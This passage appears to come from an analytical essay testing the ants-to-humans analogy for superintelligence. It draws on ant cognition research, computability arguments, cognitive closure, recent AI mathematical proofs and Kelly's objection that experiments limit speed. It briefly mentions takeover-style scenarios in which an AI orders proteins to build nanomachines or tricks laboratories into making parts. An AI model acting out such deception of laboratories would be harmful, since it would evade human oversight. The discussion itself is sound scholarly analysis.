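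### Whether intelligence has one scale

The analogy supports a conclusion about superintelligence only if ants, humans and machines all fall on a single scale of intelligence, with the machine roughly as far above humans as humans are above ants. The extra intelligence must also give the machine power over resources, as the analogy assumes it did for humans.

In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), Kevin Kelly argues against the idea that intelligence falls on a single scale. He asks readers to rank eight animals by intelligence, including an octopus, a gorilla, a squirrel and a parrot, but no scientific measure ranks them. A squirrel can remember where it buried several thousand acorns, which no human could do, yet its mind is much weaker than ours in other ways. Kelly thinks each mind is a bundle of many abilities, and that engineers can't maximise all of them at once. He therefore expects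 machines to differ from humans and to surpass them at many things, but he doesn't expect any single machine to surpass them at everything.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, make the objection more precise. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are many possible goals and environments, and a mind can do well with some and badly with others. A single score therefore requires a decision about how much each goal and environment counts. A system that scores 3.56 under one set of weights might score very differently under another set that is just as reasonable.

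Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI a "strange intelligence" because it combines superhuman ability at some tasks with surprising failures at others. An image classifier may recognise objects under a huge range of conditions but mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle. They think such a mistake shows only that the system has a blind spot, as humans do when an optical illusion fools them, and not that it ranks far below us, as a single scale of intelligence would suggest. Similarly, a high score on an IQ test doesn't show that an AI has the other abilities that tend to accompany a high score in people.

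The argument is right about precise scores, but a rough ranking can still be possible. Suppose we score an ant and a person from 0 to 10 on two things: finding their way home without landmarks, and everything else. The ant gets 8 and 1, and the person gets 3 and 9. The ant then scores higher overall only if navigation counts for more than about 62 per cent of the total. If the person were also better at navigation, the person would score higher whatever the weights. A superintelligence, by definition, beats the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, so most sensible weightings would rank it above them. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think people are much less likely to build such a system than one with a mixed profile, but that forecast doesn't affect how it would rank if it were built.

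A machine might gain great power even if it were better than humans in some respects and worse in others. Conitzer describes an AI that works faster, on a larger scale or with better engineering than humans, but understands the world less well in other respects. He finds this more realistic than the idea that there is little room above human intelligence. Such a system would be nothing like a human among ants, but it might still find ways around some of the limits people face.

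The objection weakens claims about distance more, because a ranking doesn't show how far apart its members are. Suppose an ant scores 1, a human 10 and a machine 19, so that the two gaps are equal. If we replace every score with its logarithm, the order stays the same, but the second gap shrinks to little more than a quarter of the first. We know nothing about intelligence that would let us choose between the two versions. The phrase "as far above humans as humans are above ants" therefore has no definite meaning until someone supplies a measure. Without one, the analogy supports the more modest claim that a more capable mind will find some options that a less capable one misses.

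Kelly also asks why humans should not already be at or near the maximum. He points out that nothing physical seems to be infinite, and infers that intelligence has a limit too. That may be true, but a limit can be far away. The speed of light, for example, is finite but about ten million times the speed of a car on a motorway. Conitzer finds it implausible that we are near the maximum, given how recently humans appeared. The human brain also runs on about 20 watts and has to fit through the birth canal, and neither restriction applies to a computer.

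### What ants can do

The simplest way to measure the gap between an ant and a human is to count their neurons. According to the popular website Green Matters, a human has over 86 billion and an ant has about 250,000, a ratio of roughly 344,000 to 1. A brain that exceeded a human's by the same ratio would have about 30,000 trillion neurons.

Such a brain would not necessarily surpass ours by as much as ours surpasses an ant's, because the total number of neurons is a poor guide to what they can do. A large leafcutter colony can have five million workers with 250,000 neurons each. Together they have more than a trillion neurons, about 15 times as many as one person, but ants have never made a vaccine. How neurons connect matters a great deal, and ants can pass far less information to each other than parts of a brain can.

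A single ant can still do impressive things with its 250,000 neurons. A desert ant may wander a long way in search of food and then walk almost straight home. It does this by path integration, which means keeping a running total of how far it has gone in each direction. If it walks 30 metres east and then 40 metres north, the total puts the nest 50 metres away in a straight line, and the ant needs no record of the route. Ants can measure distance quite accurately, according to *Numerical Cognition in Bees and Other Insects*. In one experiment, researchers glued stilts to ants' legs before the walk home, and the ants overshot the nest, apparently because they were counting steps.

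Ants can also remember what a route looks like. *CATER*, a paper on a system for tracking animals on video, describes a test that took path integration away. Researchers let each ant visit a feeding site twice, caught it on its second return just before it entered the nest, and put it back at the feeder. Its running total now placed it at home, and its species lays no scent trail. After some searching, all 14 ants retraced their earlier paths. *Using an Insect Mushroom Body Circuit to Encode Route Memory* (Ardin, Peng and colleagues, 2016) estimated from a computer model of the relevant brain region that an ant could store hundreds of separate images.

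For some tasks, the intelligence lies more in the individual ant than in the colony, although people often assume the opposite. *Individual versus collective cognition in social insects* (2017) observes that the most complex collective decision-making biologists had described in insect colonies was simple compared with the circuits that guide one ant back to her nest.

Some ants even have farms and antibiotics. Leafcutters feed chopped leaves to a fungus, which they then eat, and their ancestors began farming fungus tens of millions of years before humans planted anything. Some species carry bacteria on their bodies that produce chemicals to suppress a mould that attacks the crop. This is very close to the remedy that Conitzer's ants could not imagine, but it evolved through natural selection over a huge number of generations, without any ant having to imagine it.

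Leafcutters therefore change what the analogy compares, but they don't refute it. Ants and humans have both found ways to grow food and fight disease, and they differ mostly in how they search, as Vinge proposed. The ants' method took millions of years and gave each species a few fixed solutions. Humans went from discovering that microbes cause disease to making the first antibiotics in a few decades, and then made many more. This is good evidence that thinking can replace a lot of blind trial and error, but weaker evidence about what better thinking could add, because human scientists have already replaced much of the blind search with planned experiments.

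Ants also lose most of what they learn. In *The interplay between maze complexity, colony size, learning and memory in ants* (2017), Saar, Gilad and colleagues let desert ant colonies search a maze for food three times a day. The colonies got faster within each day and from the first day to the second, but after about two weeks they were no faster than at the start. Ants may be able to tell one another a little about a route. In 1996 Zhanna Reznikova and Boris Ryabko reported that scouts of one species could tell their nestmates how many turns led to the food, though the researchers had no direct evidence that the ants were using numbers. A person could write the route down, and other people could still use it a century later.

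### Ants and people in the same maze

Species are usually hard to compare because each faces different problems, but ants and people are both good at carrying large objects in groups. In *Comparing cooperative geometric puzzle solving in ants versus humans*, Dreyer, Haluts and colleagues (2025) therefore gave both species the same puzzle, which was to move a T-shaped load through three chambers joined by two narrow slits. The load fits through only after an indirect series of turns, and the most obvious first move is wrong.

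The researchers scaled the maze to each species and to the size of the group. The ants were longhorn crazy ants, about three millimetres long, which mistook the load for food and tried to carry it home. They worked alone and in groups of about seven and about 80. According to the Weizmann Institute's *Ants vs. Humans* (2024), the people worked alone, in groups of six to nine, and in a group of 26. To make the comparison fairer, the researchers told some groups of people not to speak or gesture and had them wear surgical masks and sunglasses. These people could communicate only by pulling on handles, which measured each person's force.

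Ants did much better at the puzzle in large groups. In *My Notes on: When Ants Are Smarter Than People*, the blogger Marco Giancotti reports that very few single ants ever solved it. Groups of about seven solved it roughly half the time, and groups of about 80 always solved it if they had enough time.

People did not gain in the same way:

| People | Approximate share that solved the puzzle in under 13 attempts |
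|---|---|
| One person | 60% |
| Group that could not talk | 17% |
| Group that could talk | 75% |

Groups that could talk also took longer because they stopped to discuss each move. The Weizmann Institute laboratory's own account, *Collective problem solving ants vs. humans*, reports that these groups performed about as well as their average member and worse than their best.

The ants' improvement came from a simple rule. In the model that Dreyer and colleagues tested, an ant that has just taken hold of the load pulls towards the nest for about ten seconds, then mostly pulls in whatever direction the load is already moving. With 80 ants on the load, one newcomer can't change its course, so it keeps going the same way for longer and slides along a wall until it reaches an opening. The steady motion works as a short-term memory, although no ant remembers anything about the puzzle. A small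 group's load changes direction too often, so it wanders and gets stuck.

The silent groups of people failed for a different reason. Each person could imagine several moves and discard the bad ones, but could not share this reasoning. They tended to go in the direction they thought the others would choose, which was usually the obvious one, and the obvious moves in this puzzle are mostly wrong.

On average people beat ants, and ants did better only where the best ant groups overlapped with the worst human ones. Some headlines overstated this result. Nautilus' *The Collective Power of Ants* (2025) announced that a group of ants beats a group of humans at problem solving. The ants also don't understand the puzzle as a group. In later experiments, large groups gained most on the hardest mazes, but in Popular Science's report on that work, the researchers cautioned against treating the colony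 as a true "hive mind".

Even so, the overlap is surprising, because eighty ants have about 20 million neurons between them, less than a four-thousandth of what one person has. If performance depended only on the number of neurons, no ant group should have come close. The gap narrowed partly because the puzzle has few possible moves, so a crude rule that keeps trying them will eventually find the right sequence. Trying molecules this way would never produce a vaccine, because there are far too many possibilities. How much an advantage in intelligence matters therefore depends heavily on the task.

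The experiment also shows that the ability of a group can differ greatly from the ability of its members. Adding ants produced a kind of memory that no single ant had, while adding people who could not talk made the human groups perform worse. Laboratories, companies and whole scientific fields do most of the work on cancer or fusion power, and they sometimes achieve much more than any member could alone. The usual analogy leaves these groups out, because it compares one ant with one human and one human with one machine. A superintelligence would have to outdo the groups, not just their cleverest member.

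Giancotti notes that the people in the maze had no pen and paper, computers or training in such puzzles, and didn't have a day to think it over. Without these aids, they outperformed the ants by a fairly small margin. People living 100,000 years ago likewise had brains about as large as ours, but no canals, farms or antibiotics. Intelligence gave humans power over resources only after they had accumulated knowledge and tools, and their population had grown, over a very long time. Comparing ants with modern humans therefore overstates how much intelligence achieved by itself.

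Defenders of the analogy can answer that an AI would start with everything people have written down, and with laboratories and factories already running, so it might turn intelligence into power much sooner than early humans did. How much sooner depends on how much of the early humans' delay came from slow thinking and how much from slow building and testing, and we can't work that out from the comparison with ants.

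## The objection that humans have already crossed the decisive threshold

No amount of teaching would get an ant to understand a vaccine, but a person who has never heard of one can grasp the idea in a few minutes. Some critics of the ant analogy think this difference matters more than the difference in number of neurons. They argue that the ability to learn to reason about anything is all-or-nothing and that humans already have it, so a superintelligence could exceed us only in speed, as a fast computer exceeds a slow one.

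### The argument from computation

In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that reads a symbol from a tape, looks up a rule, writes a symbol and moves one square along. He modelled it on a person calculating with pencil and paper. He proved that one machine of this kind can imitate any other if its tape includes a description of that machine. A system that can do this, given enough time and memory, is called Turing-complete. Nearly all programming languages are Turing-complete, and nobody has built a computer that can compute anything more. A quantum computer would only do some calculations faster.

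Damien Sullivan applied this to superintelligence on the Extropians list in July 1998. Eugene Leitl had called it presumptuous to assume that nothing could be far above humans. Sullivan replied that it was no more presumptuous than assuming that no future programming language will compute more than present ones do. He wrote that "if the computer can emulate me, I can emulate the computer", since a person can follow the rules of a Turing machine and so compute whatever any machine can, given enough memory.

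He also used the argument against people who expect an incomprehensible AI. They usually believe a computer could do everything a brain does because both only carry out computations. Sullivan found it "slightly incoherent" to rely on this and then expect the AI to become something no Turing machine could follow, though he didn't know if he could prove a contradiction. He still thought superintelligences could exist as bigger and faster minds. A human might take so long to understand one in detail that the understanding would be obsolete, like an old processor trying to break codes that a newer one changes every day.

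The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reached a similar conclusion in *The Singularity Is Far* (2008). He had "real trouble" with the notion that future AIs would be as incomprehensible to us as we are to dogs or snails. He compared it to the mistake of expecting some machine to be as far above Turing machines as Turing machines are above finite automata, which have a fixed amount of memory. A finite automaton can't check whether the brackets match in an expression of any length, because it may meet more open brackets than it can count. A Turing machine can, but there is no further jump of that kind, because every machine past that threshold can simulate every other. Aaronson inferred that people could still understand a history made by much faster minds if they played it in "extreme slow motion". If those minds were 10,000 times as fast as ours, one year of their history would take us 10,000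 years to follow.

In the same essay, Aaronson guessed that human-level AI would take many more centuries or millennia. In September 2026, he wrote in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* that "the wild prophecies have come true". His guess about timing was badly wrong, but the limit on what machines can compute doesn't depend on it.

A better objection is that an ant's neurons might also make a Turing-complete computer if someone wired them the right way and added enough memory. If so, Turing-completeness can't be what separates us from ants. Defenders of the threshold can answer that nobody can teach an ant to follow an arbitrary list of rules, whereas most children learn to. This reply is reasonable, but it replaces a theorem about machines with a claim about how humans learn, and that claim needs its own support.

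### Universal explainers

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch calls people "universal explainers", meaning that they can come to understand anything that has an explanation. He thinks abilities like this arrive in jumps. For example, Roman numerals need new symbols as numbers get larger, but ten digits and a rule about their position are enough to write any whole number. Deutsch believes that our ancestors made a similar jump when they became able to create new explanations, and that no higher jump remains.

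Deutsch defends this with a dilemma. Suppose another mind understands something that we can't. If it has more speed or memory, we can make up the difference with computers, much as we already do with pencil and paper. If no amount of speed or memory would help, then part of the world is beyond human explanation, and he thinks believing this is no better than believing in the supernatural.

The second half of the dilemma is weaker than the first. Something humans can't grasp might have a natural explanation in concepts that human brains don't form. The example of numerals also shows that a system can be universal for one class of things and not for others. Ten digits are enough to write every whole number, but not to write the square root of 2 in full. Similarly, a mind might be able to form every explanation of a certain kind and never notice that there were other kinds.

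People also differ greatly in what they can learn. Given eternal youth and a good library, some people would presumably work out quantum mechanics for themselves, and others never would. If both groups are universal explainers, being one guarantees less than it seems to. If only the first group are, there must be a line somewhere among humans, and nobody has said where it is. Universality could also come in degrees, and then a machine could have more of it than any human.

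### Language, culture and stone tools

In *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, the philosopher Magnus Vinding argues from history instead. He accepts that modern humans are vastly more capable than chimpanzees, but he attributes this mainly to two changes that can happen only once, which he calls "zero-to-one" differences. People acquired a symbolic language that could represent complex ideas, and they began to improve on the tools of earlier generations. Physicists can already predict the motions of the planets very accurately, so a greater mind could improve their predictions but could not repeat the step from having no physics to some.

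Vinding draws support from two people who had debated superintelligence on the Extropians list. Robin Hanson thinks goldfish fail to understand us mainly because they seem incapable of abstract thought, whereas humans have sciences of how minds work. Ramez Naam gives the example of a Matrioshka brain, a hypothetical mass of computers that surrounds a star and runs on its light. He can understand some things about it, whereas no chimpanzee understands anything comparable about a human government. He can calculate the most computing it could do in the star's lifetime and the shortest time a signal would need to reach another star. He also expects the programs inside it to compete, because even their resources are finite.

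Knowing such limits isn't enough to predict what a larger mind will do within them, just as knowing how much fuel an aircraft carries isn't enough to predict where it will land.

Vinding's argument also rests on the long delay between the appearance of modern brains and that of modern technology. In the online discussion *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, one participant dates our species to about 200,000 years ago, farming to 12,000, the first known city to 9,000 and writing to perhaps 5,000. On these figures, people with much the same brains as ours did not farm for 94 per cent of their history, and for most of that history their best-known technology was stone tools.

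Another participant cites the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who describes European explorers dying in places where the local people knew how to survive. Henrich also describes isolated groups that lost the ability to make complex technology such as boats after their numbers fell. The explorers were presumably as intelligent as the local people, and the groups that forgot how to build boats had not become stupid. Much of what a human brain seems able to do on its own depends on knowledge passed on by other people.

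This is a serious problem for anyone who argues that a better brain gave humans control of the Earth and that a still better one would take it from them. But AI could still have a large advantage, because it may be much better than humans at accumulating knowledge. Raising and training a human expert takes 20 or 30 years, and most of the expertise is lost when the expert dies. Engineers can copy a trained AI in minutes, and every copy has all the knowledge of the original. One participant in the discussion imagines waking up for one day each month while everyone else carries on as normal, and expects to feel completely overwhelmed after a few such days.

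We also can't easily know that no zero-to-one changes remain. An observer of the Earth ten million years ago could have listed nervous systems, learning and tool use as steps that life could take only once, but probably would not have thought to add written language. The post that began the discussion leaves the question open. It notes that leopards sometimes kill chimpanzees, although chimpanzees are more intelligent, so a modest lead in intelligence doesn't bring control. Humans seem to have crossed some threshold that chimpanzees have not, and there might be another one above us.

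### Speed, memory and scale

Turing's definition of universality sets no limit on how long a computation takes. Suppose a machine performs 10¹⁵ steps a second, and a person carries out the same steps at one a second without sleeping. The person would need about 32 million years to reproduce one second of the machine's work. Sullivan is right that a human can emulate the computer, but no one lives long enough to finish. If eight billion people shared the steps equally, they would finish in about a day and a half, but only if no step had to wait for the result of another.

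People can often understand a calculation without following every step. A machine might add up the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000,000 one at a time. A person can instead pair 1 with 1,000,000, 2 with 999,999 and so on. This makes 500,000 pairs that each add up to 1,000,001, so the total is 500,000,500,000. The 32 million years is therefore a worst case, for work that has no shorter explanation. Some of a superintelligence's work would surely be like that, but nobody knows how much.

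Following every step may not bring understanding either. Someone could do all the arithmetic in a chess program by hand and arrive at an excellent move without knowing why it was good. Sullivan and Aaronson show that humans could reproduce a superintelligence's thoughts, given enough time and memory, but their argument also requires that humans could understand those thoughts.

Chess also shows how much a difference of quantity can matter. Vinding uses the game to argue that human ability ranges widely and that the best people are already fairly near the top. On the Elo scale, which predicts results from the difference between two players' ratings, a beginner has about 300 points and Magnus Carlsen holds the human record of 2882. Vinding cites estimates of around 3600 for the best possible player. At his peak, Carlsen was about 2,600 points above a beginner and only about 700 below that estimate.

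But the formula behind the scale gives the weaker player an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(*d*/400)), where *d* is the difference in ratings. For a difference of 718 points this is 0.016, so Carlsen would score between one and two points in a hundred games. He would lose almost every time, even though he knows the same rules as the machine and could understand most of its moves if someone explained them. Real conflicts are often less one-sided than chess, since rivals can gain by cooperating and a reckless driver can beat a cleverer one in a game of chicken. Still, the fact that a superintelligence's advantage is only quantitative is little reason to worry less about competing with it.

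### Concepts that humans might be unable to form

Cognitive closure is the inability of a kind of mind to form certain concepts, however long it tries. The philosopher Colin McGinn introduced the idea in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989). He argued that some natural property of the brain explains consciousness but that humans can't form a concept of it. In his view, we know consciousness only by introspection and the brain only through our senses, and neither can lead us to the property that connects them. He thought this property wasn't miraculous and that a different kind of mind might find it quite ordinary.

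The linguist Noam Chomsky argues more generally that some questions are problems, which humans can hope to solve, and others are mysteries, which are beyond them. A rat can learn many mazes, but he thinks it could never learn one where it has to turn at the second, third, fifth, seventh and eleventh junctions, because it has no concept of a prime number. Chomsky sees the human mind as another biological organ. Its built-in structure lets children learn a language from limited evidence, but also prevents them from learning other conceivable languages in that way. He expects our ability to form scientific theories to be limited for the same reason.

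The philosopher Daniel Dennett replied in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995) that the comparison with animals fails, because a monkey can't even understand a question about electrons, whereas we understand the questions that are supposed to be beyond us. This is a good reply about consciousness, but it is weaker against the possibility of questions that no human has ever thought to ask, which matter most for the ant analogy.

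Turing's theorem doesn't rule out cognitive closure, because a person could learn to calculate with a theory's equations and get every prediction right without grasping what the theory said about the world. But there is little evidence for closure. People have failed to explain consciousness for centuries, but they failed to explain heredity for more than two thousand years before succeeding. Even if McGinn is right, a mind that understood consciousness would not automatically be able to cure ageing or build a cheap fusion reactor. Closure would support the bold claims about superintelligence only if it covered the ideas needed to solve practical problems like these.

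### Finding, understanding and checking

Much of the disagreement comes from treating three abilities as one: finding a solution, understanding it once someone else has found it, and checking that it is correct. Yudkowsky's definition of smartness already separated what a mind can invent from what it finds obvious in retrospect. Ants can do none of the three for a vaccine. Humans could fall far behind AI at finding solutions and still understand and check them. The best evidence so far comes from mathematics in 2026, because AI has solved many problems there that defeated human experts.

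One of these problems is to connect a set of points as cheaply as possible. Suppose three towns need a cable network, and the possible cables cost 3, 4 and 6. The best choice is to lay the first two for 7, since the third would only close a loop. The result is called a minimum spanning tree. A simple method sorts all the possible cables by cost and adds each one unless it closes a loop, but sorting billions of cables takes a long time. The ideal is a linear-time method, whose running time grows only in proportion to the size of the network. No method can do fundamentally better, because it has to look at every cable at least once.

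Computer scientists already had a linear-time method that relied on random choices. According to Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, their best method without random choices took time proportional to *n* × α(*n*), where *n* is the size of the network. α grows so slowly that it would not exceed 4 for any network people could ever build, so removing it makes almost no practical difference. But how to remove it was a famous open problem for decades, and Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, spent about two years on it.

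Khanna, Putterman and Song solved the problem in November 2026 in *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*. They wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", specifically OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, with very little intellectual help from humans. They carefully verified the ideas, then simplified and clarified them.

In 2002 Seth Pettie and Vijaya Ramachandran published a method and proved that no method that works by comparing costs could be faster by more than a constant factor. They couldn't say how fast it was, but if any such method takes linear time, theirs must too. So for 24 years people seem to have had an algorithm that was essentially as good as possible, but no proof of its speed.

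The AI was better than human experts at finding the solution, but the experts could understand it. It is hard to simplify a complicated algorithm without knowing what its parts do. Scientific American reports a similar case, in which two groups of cryptographers submitted papers on the same day proving the same result, and both credited OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra with the core ideas. In another case, according to Harvard (2026), an AI proved a result about gluons, the particles that hold atomic nuclei together, after running for 12 hours. Four physicists then broke the solution down, checked the calculations by hand and wrote the paper within a week.

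### A proof that people could check before they understood it

People were slower to understand the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which limits how far the number of primes up to a given size can differ from a standard estimate. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof he had found with the company's AI, Claude. He released it as about 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof against fixed logical rules.

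People checked the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in a day. In the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), volunteers certified that the proof was correct. Experts had already read the formal statement of the hypothesis to make sure it said what mathematicians mean, and computers did the rest. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) mentions that bugs in Lean once allowed proofs that 0 = 1. The volunteers guarded against this by running several independently written checkers, two of which have been proved unable to accept a false proof.

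Maier (2026) reported in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* on 23 November that no one, including Alpöge, could yet explain the whole argument. A version in ordinary prose ran to about 60,000 pages, according to Landymore (2026) in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Aaronson thought human mathematicians, who move "only at biological speeds", would probably need years to reconstruct the ideas themselves.

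They started quickly. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page guide, written using three AI systems, that reduces the hypothesis to 13 statements it does not prove. Rubinstein also reports that, five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic worked with Claude to produce a version of about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2 December 2026) gives a short derivation that leaves one arithmetical bound unproved.

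Alpöge saw some of the central ideas from the start. He writes that he led Claude to the right setting and that it then "far outpaced" him. For example, Claude suggested repeating a certain construction √*X* times when studying the primes up to a number *X*. Alpöge says this will make other mathematicians fall out of their chairs, and then asks what else it could have been. He could not find the answer himself, but it made sense to him once he saw it.

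De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof must be intelligible to humans and give them insight. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic* (2026), the Clay Mathematics Institute will likewise withhold its $1 million prize until mathematicians understand the argument. Insight is a large part of why people do mathematics, and a certificate from Lean doesn't provide it. But a person who only needs to know whether the hypothesis is true can now rely on the certificate. Such checks let humans make some use of solutions they can't follow, an option ants don't have.

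Checking by computer is much more limited outside mathematics. Lean works because mathematicians can state exactly what they want to prove. Nobody can write a complete formal definition of a safe drug, so a computer can't certify a superintelligence's drug design in the same way.

### What today's AI can and cannot tell us about a larger gap

In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, the mathematician Kit Yates (2026) thinks people will look back on the proof as the moment they realised that AI had overtaken them in perhaps the hardest kind of thinking. He may be right about finding proofs. But if AI were already as far beyond mathematicians as humans are beyond ants, Khanna and his colleagues could not have simplified its algorithm, and Alpöge could not have seen why its suggestion was good.

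AI can also help people understand its work. In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof of the unique games conjecture, a statement about which problems are hard to solve even approximately. Moshkovitz had worked towards proving it for much of her career. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes messages in which she called part of the proof "alien craziness" and said the paper was impossible to read without AI help. When she asked Astra for some of the main claims, it gathered them from all over the paper. She thought humans had a lot to learn from "the aliens".

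These cases are much weaker evidence about later systems. They are partly a biased sample, since people write clear papers about the AI results they have managed to understand. The proof of the unique games conjecture was one of 372 results that OpenAI released together, and Aaronson wrote the next day that apparently almost none of the proofs had yet been understood by any human. Present systems also learned their mathematics mostly from human writing, which helps explain why their ideas are often close to human ones. A later system might do the equivalent of centuries of human work, develop its own concepts in the process, and have little reason to translate them.

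We would expect humans to understand much of today's AI mathematics whether or not a far more capable system would be beyond them. Their understanding it now therefore barely changes the probability of a later gap as large as the one between ants and humans. A more informative test would be to track how long people take to understand AI proofs as the systems improve, with other AIs helping to explain them. If the best mathematicians kept failing to understand even short, computer-checked proofs, cognitive closure would become much more plausible. Failure to understand 60,000-page proofs would be weaker evidence, because they might just take too long to read.

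## The objection that thinking cannot replace experiment and waiting

In *Thinkism* (2008), Kevin Kelly argues that people who expect a sudden singularity overlook the need to collect facts about the world. Medicine and physics take more than thought and computing, because someone has to find out what cells and particles do. Mathematicians can work without a laboratory. For example, when Claude worked on the Riemann hypothesis, it could test its ideas with more thought and computing, and a computer could check the finished proof.

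Kelly imagines a smarter-than-human AI appearing on 12 February 2045, Ray Kurzweil's 97th birthday. Some believers expect it to order proteins from laboratories, as in Yudkowsky's explosion scenario, and to have its first nanomachine about two days later. Kelly expects "not much" to happen the next day. He thinks the believers confuse intelligence with work.

He writes that no mind could learn how a cell ages by reading and thinking about every published paper, because scientists don't yet have enough of the right data. It also couldn't produce a working fusion reactor in a day by studying the records of past nuclear experiments. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

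The collider example overstates the need for new experiments. Einstein worked out special relativity in 1905 by thinking about other people's results, without running an experiment himself. Much smarter physicists might make a similar discovery from today's collider data. But Kelly agrees that an AI would speed up science and ask questions no human would ask. He denies that it would produce instant discoveries within a day or even a year of its arrival.

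### Data and waiting

The objection claims that some questions can't be answered without new data, and that gathering data takes calendar time, which faster thought doesn't shorten. These are separate claims, because a question can need new data without needing a long wait. A programmer who wants to know which of two programs runs faster needs new data but can get it in seconds. A study of whether a drug delays death may have to wait 20 years, even though it needs only a simple fact about each patient.

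Suppose a cure needs 20 experiments, each designed using the results of the one before, and each takes six months to plan and a year to run. The project then takes 30 years. An AI that plans instantly would cut this to 20 years. To finish in five years, it would have to either run each experiment in three months or learn enough from each one to need only five. The replies to Kelly argue for both possibilities.

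### Faster experiments

*Think Twice* (2013), an online response to Kelly, suggests that researchers could make many experiments smaller. Instead of dropping a weight from the Leaning Tower of Pisa, they could drop a speck of diamond inside a microscopic vacuum chamber. A fall from the tower takes more than three seconds, while a fall of a tenth of a millimetre takes less than five thousandths of a second. This works because gravity accelerates a speck and a cannonball at the same rate. Shrinking the experiment doesn't help when researchers are studying the slow process itself, such as a person growing old.

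Laboratories can also run many experiments at once. *Think Twice* describes a robotic system that tests 1,536 compounds together, using 23 billionths of a litre of each. Running experiments together saves the most time when the experimenters know in advance what to try. If there are ten rounds of yes-or-no experiments, and the choice of each experiment depends on the earlier answers, running them all at once means covering every possible series of answers. That takes 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 experiments, and 30 rounds would take more than a billion. An AI with plenty of robots could therefore run a few rounds at once, but not dozens.

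To a mind ten million times as fast as ours, a cell culture that takes a day to grow would seem to take about 27,000 years. Human calendar time would therefore matter more to such a mind than to us, contrary to the claim in the same response that it would mean little. The mind could plan its next step very thoroughly while it waited, but the cells would not grow any sooner.

An AI could avoid some of the waiting by running experiments in simulation. Kelly expects people to run fast simulations of whole cells one day, but says they will have to check the results against real cells, which live at their own speed.

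How much simulation helps depends on what scientists already know. Nobody knows which laws govern particles at energies beyond the reach of present colliders, so a simulation can only show what each proposed law predicts. Simulating cells is more promising, because cells obey physical laws that scientists know well. But biologists lack both a full description of what is in a cell and enough computing power to simulate all of it. A superintelligence might reduce the shortage of computing power by designing better chips and programs.

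Checking a simulation may also take less time than Kelly suggests. Hospitals have records and stored blood samples from people who have since grown old and died, so researchers can test a model of ageing against decades of existing data. The records cannot show what a new drug does, because nobody has taken it. To test new drugs, Amodei thinks researchers may most need a reliable biomarker, such as a substance in the blood that shows how far a person has aged. They could then see within months whether a drug seemed to work. They would still need evidence that changing the marker changes how long people live, since a drug could improve the marker without affecting ageing.

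### More from the same data

The other way to finish sooner is to need fewer experiments. *Think Twice* lists inventions that people could have made much earlier. The ancient Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had everything they needed to build a hot-air balloon, but as far as we know nobody flew one until 1783. The Assyrians had a lens about 2,700 years ago, but nobody saw a cell through a microscope until the seventeenth century.

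These cases show that people can have the knowledge needed for a discovery centuries before anyone makes it. However, we pick them out with hindsight. A Greek inventor could have thought of many machines that sounded as plausible as a balloon, and would have had to build them to find out which flew.

*Think Twice* also mentions a study in which half the participants recognised Napoleon in a portrait of only 6 by 7 pixels, or about 168 bits. They could do this because they already knew his face, and picking one face out of 4,096 familiar ones takes 12 bits. The same picture could not have taught them what a stranger looked like. A mind with a lot of relevant knowledge can therefore learn a great deal from a little data, but it has to get that knowledge from somewhere.

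Yudkowsky (2008) makes a much bolder claim in *That Alien Message*, a short story meant to show that even Einstein came nowhere near using his data efficiently. In the story, the stars begin to flicker, one each second, and spell out a picture in binary code. Humans, who are much cleverer in this world than in ours, have ten years to study each picture before the next arrives. By the third picture, they have worked out a good part of the physics of the universe it came from.

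Yudkowsky accepts that a single bit cannot be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability. Even so, twenty bits could in principle be enough to pick one hypothesis out of a million, and the first picture in the story has more than four million bits. His ideal is Solomonoff induction, a method that considers every hypothesis a computer program can express. A hypothesis that needs a program *L* bits long starts with a probability of roughly 2^(−*L*), so simpler hypotheses start out more probable, and each observation then adjusts the probabilities. The method needs infinite computing power, so no real machine could carry it out in full.

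The humans in *That Alien Message* still rely on experiments. They eventually read the senders' physics papers and learn far more from them than the senders had. They also trick the senders' laboratories into making the parts for their first nanomachines. The story is about getting more out of others' data and equipment, which is more plausible than doing without them.

### The falling apple

The story's best-known passage says that a superintelligence with a webcam would have thought of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as a possible explanation by the third frame of a falling apple, though it might still prefer Newton's theory.

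Three frames are the fewest that can reveal acceleration. If they are a tenth of a second apart and the apple starts from rest, it falls 4.9 centimetres before the second frame and another 14.7 before the third. The second drop is 9.8 centimetres longer, so the apple is speeding up, and that difference gives its acceleration.

The computational physicist who blogs as titotal replied in 2023 that the frames would not show why the apple speeds up. In Newton's theory, all masses attract each other, but nobody could see this on a webcam. The attraction between two 100-gram apples half a metre apart would move each one about a billionth of a metre in ten seconds, and a gentle breeze pushes billions of times harder. The AI would see two apples fall without moving closer together, which would look like evidence against Newton's theory.

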